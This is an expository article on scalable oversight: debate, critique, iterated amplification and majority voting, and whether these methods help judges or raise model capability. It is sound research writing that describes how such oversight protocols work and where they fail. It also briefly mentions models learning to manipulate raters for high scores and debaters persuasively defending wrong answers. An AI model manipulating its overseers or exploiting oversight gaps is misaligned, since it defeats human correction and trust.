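# Debate, critique and self-consistency: when AI oversight methods also raise capability

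## What is an oversight protocol, and whose ability does it raise?

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure by which a person, or a weaker AI model, judges the work of a stronger model, often with help from AI. Developers already rely on such judgement when they train language models to give answers like the ones people rated highly. This works only while the raters can tell good work from bad. Since the late 2010s, researchers have looked for procedures that would still work when raters can't, under the names scalable oversight and amplified oversight. The best known are debate, in which two models argue in front of a judge, and critique, in which one model describes the faults in another's work. Self-consistency, which means asking one model the same question many times and taking the most common answer, originated outside this research and was added later.

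These methods all use additional model calls on a question, which can also improve the answer. So a method that researchers built to oversee AI may also make the AI more capable, either while the method runs or permanently, if a developer trains on the results.

### Work that the supervisor cannot check

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, write that human ratings are useful because, for complex language tasks, people find it easier to recognise a good output than to write one. That advantage is lost when recognising a good output is also too hard. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than we are at most of the skills a task needs. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give the example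 of a model that writes legal contracts thousands of pages long. Even expert lawyers would need so much time to verify one contract that rating it would be prohibitively expensive. They want oversight to provide feedback as good as that of a person who understood every reason the system had for its output and could reflect on it without limit. Since no such person exists, they propose using the AI itself to reveal those reasons.

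Watching the AI more closely does not solve this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that an overseer who observes every step of a more competent agent still does not know whether the agent is right. A protocol has to build a signal of correctness from weaker evidence, which adds the risk that the signal strongly favors a wrong answer.

Most of what anyone knows about these protocols comes from experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using them in production. (Labs do not document everything, so this is weaker than saying that none does.)

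### One contract, three protocols

Suppose a company has signed a 3,000-page supply contract, and a manager asks a model whether the company can leave before 2030 without paying a fee. The model answers yes. The manager has no legal training and only one afternoon to check the answer.

With critique, a second model, the critic, reads the contract and the answer and looks for faults. It reports that clause 212 does allow an early exit, but that schedule 9 imposes a fee on anyone who uses that clause. The manager now has two passages to read instead of 3,000 pages. Shah and colleagues say that the AI does the hard work of finding and explaining a subtle flaw, while the person does the easier work of deciding whether it really is one. The method's weakness is that the manager may be unable to tell a sound criticism from a clever but mistaken one.

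Debate answers that difficulty by letting another model criticise the criticism. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version in which two models state their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each model gains only what the other loses. One debater tells the manager that the company can leave free of charge, and the other cites schedule 9. The first replies that amendment 4 abolished the fee, and the second points out that amendment 4 covers only the northern depots. They go on until they disagree about something the manager can settle by reading one sentence.

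Debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Where the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy. They support it with an analogy from complexity theory. A fast judge who checks a proposed solution without help can handle the class of problems called NP. If the same judge watches two perfect debaters, the judge can handle PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge sees only the one path that two strong opponents chose through the tree of possible arguments. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go cannot evaluate a champion's move but can count the score once two champions have played the game out.

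The word "debate" has a second meaning that causes much confusion. In multi-agent debate, several models exchange answers and revise them over a few rounds to reach a better joint answer. It usually has no weaker judge, unlike the judged debate that Irving and colleagues proposed.

Self-consistency takes the most common answer from repeated runs, without any argument. A program asks the model the contract question forty times, with some randomness in how the model words its reasoning. Thirty-one runs end in "no" and nine in "yes", so the answer is "no", and the manager's first "yes" was one of the nine. The manager learns how divided the runs were but gets no clause to look up. If the model tends to misread schedule 9, all forty runs can make the same mistake.

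### Who got better?

Suppose the manager, with one of these protocols, now gets such questions right more often. Three different things might have improved.

The first possibility is a judging gain, meaning that the overseer has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Experimenters measure it by comparing judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge gets right, for the same judge with and without the protocol. In the one experiment that Irving and colleagues ran, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debating agents chose the pixels.

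But judge accuracy can be misleading. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) demonstrates this with OpenTrust, a deliberately useless protocol in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a weak judge following OpenTrust would be highly accurate without exercising any oversight. A rise in judge accuracy may therefore reflect only the model's ability. For a protocol to count as oversight, the judge's verdict has to depend on whether the model is right.

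A run-time gain is an improvement in the answers of the whole system (model, critics, opponents, votes and judge) while the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. The measure is the system's accuracy at matched compute. If a debate about the contract takes twenty model calls, it should be compared with the best use of twenty calls without a debate, such as a vote over twenty samples. Comparing the debate with a single answer would mostly show that more computation helps.

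A training gain is an improvement in the model itself that comes from using the protocol's output to train it. The measure is the trained model's accuracy when it answers alone and only once, with no critic or opponent. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that people think of scalable oversight in two ways, as a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy and as a run-time check that catches the model when it says something false. Irving and colleagues had training in mind. They wrote that after training, one can skip the debate once the models have stated their answers.

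A single score can reflect more than one of these gains. In Anthropic's experiment, people answered exam and reading-comprehension questions under time pressure while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than they did alone, which is a judging gain, and substantially better than the assistant did alone, which is a run-time gain. Compute was not matched in the second comparison, since the system included a human brain. The same score measured both gains because the person who judged the assistant's claims also gave the final answer.

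Either gain can also occur without the other. If the model was already right about the contract, a debate can help the manager see that without improving the answer. Voting can improve the answer with no overseer involved. Training of this kind can also make a model less capable. Irving and colleagues worried that debate training would use capacity for arguing that could have gone into knowing the answer, leaving safer models weaker than their rivals. They were hopeful partly because they thought that constructing reasons and counterarguments is a good way to think, and that strong models might come to do it internally. They feared that nobody would use a safety method that made models worse, and they did not regard greater capability as a side effect to avoid.

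### Amplification was part of the design

The idea behind debate predates debate itself, and it was about raising capability from the start. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, used the term capability amplification for a procedure that calls a weak system many times to reach more intelligent judgements than the system gives in one call. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) explains the idea using AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program with a neural network that can suggest moves without searching ahead. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 steps of search guided by that network, and the search finds better moves than the network alone. Training then teaches the network to predict what the search will choose. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better choices to learn from.

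Go has rules that say who won. Most human questions have nothing of the kind, and Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, put a person where the search had been. They call the method iterated amplification. Applied to the contract, it would go like this:

1. A person, H, receives the question and breaks it into smaller ones: which clauses allow an early exit, what fees attach to them, whether any amendment changes the fees.
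2. Copies of the current model, X, answer the smaller questions.
3. H combines the replies into a final answer. The authors write Amplify^H(X) for the whole team, the person plus the copies.
4. Training teaches X to give the team's final answer directly, in one call.
5. The improved X replaces the old copies, and H starts again with harder questions.

At first X answers at random, so the team does no better than H alone, and X learns only the simple answers that H can give without help. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones for X, and X learns those answers too. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model to imitate how H splits questions and combines replies, and used it to produce the training data. OpenAI described the hoped-for result as a fully automated system that solves highly composite tasks despite starting with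 no direct training signal for them.

The method does not need efficient teamwork. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the team's answers are still worth imitating.

Their experiments were small, using five algorithmic puzzles and a hand-written program in place of the person. One puzzle gives the model a shuffling rule for 64 items and asks where an item lands after the rule has been applied up to 64 times. Applying the rule 2k times can be split into applying it k times and then k times again. X learned the puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. The training curves show two of the gains separately. Throughout training, the team was more accurate than X alone,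 which is the run-time gain, though this comparison doesn't control for compute. X's own accuracy rose as it imitated the team, which is the training gain. The experiments don't show whether people can split up real contracts, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

Part of the oversight here comes from the amplification itself. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which the amplified team, a person with access to the model, both sets the answers that the model learns to imitate and inspects the model during training. Anything that makes this team more capable also raises the standard that the model is learning to meet, so this design cannot improve oversight in this way without also improving the model.

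Christiano and colleagues expected iterated amplification to be safe because of where the model's goal comes from. A model trained to maximise a measurable proxy, such as user satisfaction, may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Iterated amplification uses no such external score. The goal is implicit in how H weighs and combines the replies, and X is supposed to learn it along with the competence. An earlier essay by Christiano adds the condition that developers should start with a system whose goals are already close to the right ones, and strengthen it only in ways that preserve this. He thought that searching for the best way to achieve a simple real-world goal would fail this condition, but that letting the system "think longer" might meet it.

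Both steps of the cycle are open to objection. A commenter on the essay argued that the imitation step is harder to make safe, because ordinary supervised learning does not guarantee that a model trained to imitate an aligned team will itself be aligned. In the teamwork step, each copy sees only one small question, so a team of well-meaning copies could put together a plan whose purpose none of them can see. The 2018 experiments measured accuracy on puzzles, so they provided a small demonstration of the capability gains but did not test either safety concern, and the case for safety still rested on argument.

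Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they treat the two as near equivalents. In theory, both can answer questions in PSPACE, debate through an adversarial game and amplification by recursively asking subquestions.

### The generation–verification gap

These schemes all assume that someone can check an answer more easily than produce it. The generation–verification gap is how much better a model is at checking answers than at producing them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, illustrate it with a model that does better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?". They distinguish factual gaps like this one from computational gaps, where a solution is hard to find but easy to test, and from aesthetic gaps, where a reader can recognise great prose without being able to write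 it.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a definition that turns the gap into a quantity of improvement. Take a model f that produces answers and a checker g, which may be the same model. Let J be the average score of a set of answers. Then, if the checker's verdicts serve as a filter,

gap(f, g) = J(answers of f that g lets through) − J(all answers of f).

A checker can help a great deal even if it accepts nearly half of all wrong answers. Suppose the model gets 60 of 100 contract questions right, and the checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers are right and the gap is 15 points. The gap is positive whenever the checker accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. A checker that accepts everything would give the correct verdict 60% of the time but add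 nothing, so Davidson and colleagues subtract from a checker's score what it could have got by always giving the more common verdict.

A run-time gain that comes from filtering equals the gap. For a training gain, Song and colleagues show that a model trained to reproduce the filtered answers improves by at least the gap minus its error in copying them. With a gap of 15 points and a copying error of 2, the model must gain at least 13 points. The judging gain concerns the checker's side of the formula. The manager cannot judge a bare "yes", so the manager's gap is about zero. Critique and debate aim to widen that gap by reducing the question to something the manager can verify.

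With nearly every method of checking, Song and colleagues found no positive gap on mathematics problems for the smallest models they tried, although those models solved a fair number of the problems. When one model checked another, the gap grew with the checker's ability and shrank with the ability of the model that produced the answers. This is awkward for oversight, because the protocols are meant for weak checkers judging strong producers. When a model trained repeatedly on its own filtered answers, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds, so this kind of training stops producing gains unless something improves the checker.

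Davidson and colleagues studied where the factual gap comes from by teaching invented facts to eight open models. In every case, the models could verify a fact before they could state it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a matching pattern on real stock prices and basketball scores, with a gap for thinly covered years that closed where coverage was dense. But when the researchers retrained their models on a changed fact, the models stated the new answer and still accepted the old one as correct too. A checker like this would accept an out-of-date reading of the contract as well as the current one.

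### Why a vote counts as oversight

Researchers introduced self-consistency in 2022 to get more right answers on reasoning problems, not to supervise models. It became an oversight tool because a majority vote is a kind of checker. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines a verifier as any function that picks one answer from several samples, and counts the gap as positive when the picked answer is right more often than a single sample. Majority voting met that test on three of the datasets used in the paper. Agreement among samples can therefore stand in for a grade when none exists, and oversight research set out to solve this problem of missing grades.

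Other consistency checks follow the same logic. Shah and colleagues discuss methods that search a model's internals for a feature that classifies a statement and its negation in opposite ways, in the hope that the feature tracks what the model represents as true. But they also report that arbitrary features satisfy this condition equally well. Different models can also check each other. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a model of the same size from a different family detected errors as well as a substantially stronger one did. On open-ended trivia questions, the stronger checker was better, presumably because finding errors there requires knowledge that the first model lacks.

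The manager can take the 31-to-9 split as a warning that the question should go to a lawyer. The forty runs also give a more reliable answer than the first "yes", and a developer could use that answer as a training label for the next version of the model. A unanimous vote would give no warning, even if all forty runs had misread schedule 9, and training on that mistake would only make the model more confident in it.

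## How much does voting over a model's own answers add?

Voting is the simplest of these methods to analyse, because the result depends only on how often the model gives each answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced voting for models that reason in writing before they answer, and counted only the final answers. They expected this to work because a hard problem often has several routes to its one right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. Voting requires a program that can check whether two answers are the same, so it can be used on forty verdicts on an exit fee but not on forty draft letters to the supplier.

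### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose that each run on the manager's yes-or-no question is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. Three votes give the right answer if all three runs are right (0.6³, or 21.6%) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%), which makes 64.8%. For an odd number of votes n, each with a chance p of being right, the formula is

P(vote is right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2,

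where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs are right. Nine votes are right about 73% of the time, and a very large number are almost always right. But if each run is right only 40% of the time, nine votes are right about 27% of the time, and adding votes makes things worse.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30% of the time. Suppose the manager asks such a model how large the exit fee is. If the wrong runs are spread over dozens of sums, the right sum still gets the most votes. But if 40% of the runs misread schedule 9 in the same way, the wrong sum they all report gets the most votes.

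Voting also adds less in practice than the formula suggests, because a model that scores 60% on a benchmark does not have a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. Suppose it has an 80% chance on half of the questions and a 40% chance on the other half. Nine votes raise accuracy on the easier half to 98% and lower it on the harder half to 27%, for an average of 62% instead of 73%. With very many votes the average would fall to 50%, since the model would get every easier question right and every harder one wrong.

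Another way to describe this is that errors are correlated: if one run gets a question wrong, another run probably will too. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives a formula for how many independent votes N correlated ones are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two runs. At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6 independent ones, and no number of votes would be worth more than 3.3.

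### What voting adds in practice

Voting produced large gains in the original experiments. Wang and colleagues sampled forty answers from Google's PaLM-540B to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and took the most common one. This raised accuracy from 56.5% with a single answer to 74.4%. The much weaker UL2-20B improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%, presumably because its most common answer was seldom right.

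Recent measurements mostly use harder tests and better models. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took 512 votes from open reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) averaged the results of 23 small open models with nine votes each. Debates that generated the same number of responses did no better overall. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and took 64 votes from two small models without reasoning training.

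| Model | Test | One answer | Votes | After voting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | AIME 2025 (mathematics competition) | 91.8% | 512 | 97.0% | Fu and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b | HMMT 2025 (mathematics competition) | 78.9% | 512 | 92.9% | Fu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 512 | 80.1% | Fu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | GPQA Diamond | 68.9% | 512 | 72.2% | Fu and colleagues |
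| 23 small models, average | GSM8K | 87.9% | 9 | 91.0% | Ferreira and colleagues |
| 23 small models, average | MMLU | 69.9% | 9 | 76.8% | Ferreira and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA Diamond | 34.2% | 64 | 36.9% | Bahuguna |
| Llama-3-8B | GPQA Diamond | 27.3% | 64 | 31.3% | Bahuguna |

Gains from voting look smaller on better models partly because those models have fewer errors left to fix. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared four reasoning models with four others on 500 competition problems. Going from one vote to eight added 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, but in both groups it removed about a quarter of the remaining errors.

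The small average gains in the last two rows hide many losses. Bahuguna found that voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 66% for Llama-3-8B. The averages still rose because a few questions gained as much as 70 points. The losses follow from the mixed-question arithmetic, since the vote almost never gets a question right if the model gets it right only one time in five. Such a loss matters less than it sounds, because the model's answers to that question were already too unreliable to use.

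All these comparisons are between many responses and one, so they don't show that voting is the best use of the extra computation. Fu and colleagues report that raising Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025 took 511 additional responses per question, or 100 million additional tokens. Althoubi's data allow a rough comparison with longer thinking, because Qwen3 can run with its reasoning switched on or off. Switching it on used 4.5 times as many tokens and made a single answer 10 to 15 points more accurate. Voting over eight answers with reasoning off used about eight times as many tokens and added 4.6 points.

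When computation is limited, extra votes can lower a model's score. Nitarach entered open models in a contest that allowed one chip and five hours for fifty olympiad-level problems. With eight votes, gpt-oss-20b solved 31 problems on average. With 32 votes it solved 26, because each attempt had less time and became less accurate. The larger gpt-oss-120b averaged 39.3 with eight votes, and none of Nitarach's changes to its prompts or sampling reliably improved on that.

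A better way of choosing among the same responses could improve on voting. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took a vote over sixteen responses from each of three open reasoning models on each of 150 recent competition problems. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the sixteen responses was right 87.7% of the time. A perfect selector would therefore add about nine points. It could not correct more than half of the wrong votes, because no response contained the right answer.

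Ma and Zhang then asked the same models for eight more responses, and replaced the voted answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. This rarely changed anything. It worked better when the models wrote programs to solve the problem and a computer ran them. When six of the eight programs had to agree, this method corrected 2.6 answers per hundred and made no correct answer wrong. Accuracy rose when the extra responses came from a stronger model, but a vote among that model's eight responses alone scored higher than combining them with the weaker model's sixteen.

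Another method gives more weight to responses in which the model seemed confident. Fu and colleagues kept only the 10% of responses with the most confident endings, which raised gpt-oss-120b from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME 2025 but lowered it from 92.9% to 88.9% on HMMT 2025. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, with eight votes each, and none significantly beat a plain count. Filtering 512 responses may still work where weighting eight does not, but the gain looks too dependent on the benchmark to rely on.

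### Agreement as a sign of reliability

An overseer who cannot check an answer can still see how lopsided the vote was, which is often a useful sign of whether the answer is right. In Althoubi's data on Qwen3 with reasoning on, a randomly chosen right response had more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92–94% of the time on the 500 competition problems, and about 81–83% of the time on four other benchmarks.

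Agreement among a model's answers is useful for deciding which ones to check first, but even unanimous answers aren't safe to accept unchecked. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, sampled three answers from each of two models with about eight billion parameters on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. When all three answers differed, the voted answer was right 16% of the time for one model and 19% for the other. When all three agreed, it was right 52% and 74% of the time, respectively. On GPQA Diamond, Bahuguna found that Llama-3-8B was right only 28.6% of the time on the questions where its answers agreed most, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

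Reasoning reduces a model's errors, but it also makes disagreement between answers a weaker clue to the errors that remain. Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. They matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model on the competition problems, the match rate was 49% with reasoning on and 30% with it off. On GPQA Diamond it was 74% and 61%. With reasoning on, the share of questions on which fewer than half of the responses were right also fell from 37% to 14%.

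### Contradiction as proof of error

Repeating one question only reveals errors that vary from run to run, but asking related questions can reveal more. If the model tells the manager that the company can leave without paying, and also that it will owe a fee for leaving under schedule 9, the manager knows without opening the contract that one of those answers must be wrong.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this into a general test in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The tester picks questions whose true answers must satisfy some relation, even though nobody knows the answers. If the model's answers break the relation, at least one is wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

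Fluri and colleagues' main case was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human player. A person can't tell whether its evaluation of a position is correct, but can sometimes tell that two positions must have the same value. For example, the value stays the same when a board with no pawns and no castling rights is rotated, or when a player makes the only legal move. They tested 200,000 pawnless positions with rotations and reflections, and 400,000 positions from real games with other checks. Leela scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Its score shifted by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases under rotation or reflection, and in 0.05% of cases for forced moves. Some failures were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at zero once that move was played.

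Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that looked for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. Overseers of stronger models may therefore have to look for contradictions, not just wait for them to appear.

The language models of the time were far less consistent. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability of an event and of its opposite. The two should add up to 100%, but the sum was off by more than 20 percentage points for 10.9% of the pairs. They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

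Passing such checks is much weaker evidence that a model is right than failing them is that it is wrong. A model that misreads schedule 9 the same way every time will answer questions about it consistently. Improvement on one check also may not carry over to others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large failures on that check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large disagreements between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Training a model to pass a known list of checks could make the list less useful without making the model more accurate.

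### Agreement as a training reward

A developer can also use the vote to improve the model. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this through test-time reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce responses that earned a reward, and normally someone has to know which answers deserve one. *TTRL* instead has the model answer each question 64 times and treats the most common answer as correct. Each response earns 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't. The method then trains the model on 32 of the responses and later takes a new vote with the updated model.

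Training on majority-vote answers brought large gains for models that had not yet had much training in reasoning. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single answers rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the 500 competition problems, where it came close to what the same training achieved with the true answers. The trained model's single answers were also more accurate than the original model's majority vote, so it had done more than learn to imitate that vote. Zuo and colleagues trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers, but accuracy also rose on other tests.

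Some of this improvement probably came from learning to finish and state answers that a model could already find, rather than from better mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got only 25.9% of the easiest problems right, compared with 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were right. But models that already had extensive reasoning training improved too. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B went from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024, though only from 89.6% to 90.9% on the 500 problems.

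Surprisingly, this works even on hard questions, where the vote is often wrong. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, the vote gave the right answer to only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to a "lucky hit", in which a wrong response differs from the voted answer and so correctly earns 0. Suppose the right answer is 12, and of the 64 responses, four give 12, ten give 7, and fifty are spread over other wrong answers. The vote picks 7, but the fifty still earn 0, so 78% of the rewards are correct.

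Lucky hits explain less than they seem to. In the example, only the ten responses that give 7 earn a reward, so training on that question pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Lucky hits limit the damage, but the model must learn the right answers from questions where the vote is right. They also depend on wrong answers being scattered. Althoubi found that wrong answers are less scattered in reasoning models, and they can hardly be scattered on a test with four options, such as GPQA Diamond. Across the six models in the main experiment, the change on GPQA Diamond ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9, far below the gains in mathematics.

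Internal coherence maximization, also from 2025, applies a similar idea to a whole set of questions at once. It searches for a set of labels in which the model assigns each label a high probability given all the others, and no two labels contradict each other. The developer then trains the model on those labels. The search can still select a set of labels that is coherent but wrong.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways the vote can produce a wrong label. Sometimes the model's most common answer is right but a different answer happens to win in the sample, which taking more samples fixes. In the other case, the model's most common answer is wrong, and more samples only make the wrong label more certain.

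The second case is the dangerous one for oversight. Suppose the amendment did abolish the exit fee, and the 31 runs that said "no" were wrong. Training rewards those runs and gives the nine correct ones nothing, so the next vote might be 36 to 4, and a later one unanimous. At that point every response earns the same reward, and nothing in the training can bring the right answer back. In the failed training runs that Zuo and colleagues describe, poor settings instead kept the model's output highly random throughout. A training run that settles on a shared error would be harder to notice, because agreement also rises when training succeeds. It would also remove the split vote that could have warned the manager.

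## Does debate make models more accurate, or only help their judges?

Unlike a vote, a debate might correct a mistake that most of a model's runs share, since one debater with the right passage could defeat a popular wrong answer. Two separate lines of research have tested this. Studies of judged debate measure how often a judge picks the right side, while studies of multi-agent debate measure how often the debaters' joint answer is right. Judged debate has clearly helped judges who lacked information that the debaters had, but it has helped much less when judges lacked only ability. Multi-agent debate improves on a single answer, but usually by no more than a vote over the same number of answers.

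### How a weak judge could settle a hard question

Suppose two models disagree about how many clauses in the manager's 3,000-page contract impose a fee. The first model answers 40. It must also say how many of the 40 are in the first 1,500 pages, and the rest must be in the second half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent chooses which half to dispute. The first model then splits that half the same way. After about twelve rounds they disagree about a single page, which the manager can read. Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for counting prime numbers. The judge only has to add, subtract and check one case, however long the full count would take.

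Their general result treats the judge as a fast algorithm H that accepts or rejects. If one model makes a statement x about a question q, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x that H accepts", which is the class NP. If an opponent can reply with a statement y, the form becomes

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts.

Each further turn adds another alternating condition and lets the judge decide problems one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE.

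This theorem is about which questions a judge can settle with the help of a debate. Irving and colleagues gave the debaters unlimited computing power and assumed perfect play, so the opponent in the example always knows which half has the wrong count. Such debaters already know the answer, so debating cannot help them find it. Irving and colleagues also hoped that debate training would not weaken models, and noted that a trained agent could simulate a debate before answering to strengthen its answer, but they tested neither idea.

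### Judges who lack information and judges who lack ability

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues made the debaters better informed than the judge by hiding the evidence from the judge. They used difficult reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories, and each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Two copies of a model read the story, typically about 7,000 tokens long, and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge saw only their arguments and some quotations, which a program had checked against the story. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong in half of the runs, while the judge asks it questions.

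| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | 89% | 92.5% |

(The 89% comes from people who had answered such questions in earlier work, and Khan and colleagues expect it to be an underestimate for their selection.)

Debate made judges much more accurate here, but it didn't beat asking a model that had read the story. That model was right 92.5% of the time, so anyone who only wanted the answer would have done better to ask it than to have a less-informed model judge a debate. Khan and colleagues also tried some questions with no hidden text, using the same model as judge and debater, and debate did no better than asking the model directly.

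Their other main result was that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. They made the debaters more persuasive by sampling up to sixteen versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. In consultancy, the same method made the judge less accurate, because consultants defending wrong answers gained the most from it. An oversight protocol will keep working as models improve only if its judge becomes more accurate as the models become more persuasive.

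Hiding a story from the judge is a convenient substitute for the real problem, in which the judge can read everything and still not understand it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated 128 questions from each of nine tasks, and either the same model or one of three weaker models judged. In three of the tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, and judges were again more accurate with debate than without it. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the debaters and the judge had the same information. On these, debate gave a weaker judge a small advantage or none.

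Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but Kenton and colleagues warn against reading much into that, because a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. They also suspect that their judges lacked practice, because developers train models to answer questions directly and seldom to judge arguments between other models. The results on the six tasks may therefore understate what a judge trained for the job could do. But Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) write in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that the gains seen with hidden evidence have so far not carried over to tasks with little or no information gap.

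In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues let one model choose which answer to defend, as a model in use would. This setup is closer to what a developer would need for training. In consultancy, judges were equally convinced by right and wrong choices, so training on their verdicts would reinforce the model's existing mistakes. When an opponent argued back, judges accepted right choices slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often.

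### Do the debaters themselves improve?

To find out whether debate training makes models more accurate, researchers would have to test the debaters alone, before and after training. Kenton and colleagues did no debate training and say they offer no direct evidence about it. Khan and colleagues improved their debaters mainly by choosing among samples, which doesn't change the model's weights.

For *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to debate. They also trained the judge, because the judge in earlier work had believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time. In a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a member of the team reported that debate was the only protocol in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate. The speaker added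 that debate could make supervisors more accurate, but that researchers had yet to show that training with debate could make the models themselves more accurate.

Debate may help judges without making the debaters more accurate, because a debater that has to defend a wrong answer is rewarded for defending it well, which need not teach it which answer is right. To make the model more accurate through training, the developer would have to reward its choice of answer as well as its arguments, and would need a judge reliable enough for those rewards to favor the truth. The speaker also thought it was hard to decide how a judge should choose between two wrong answers so as to push the model in the right direction. He or she attributed part of the slow progress to models being poor at debating and judging, and suggested that debate would need as much human feedback as developers already collect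 for ordinary training.

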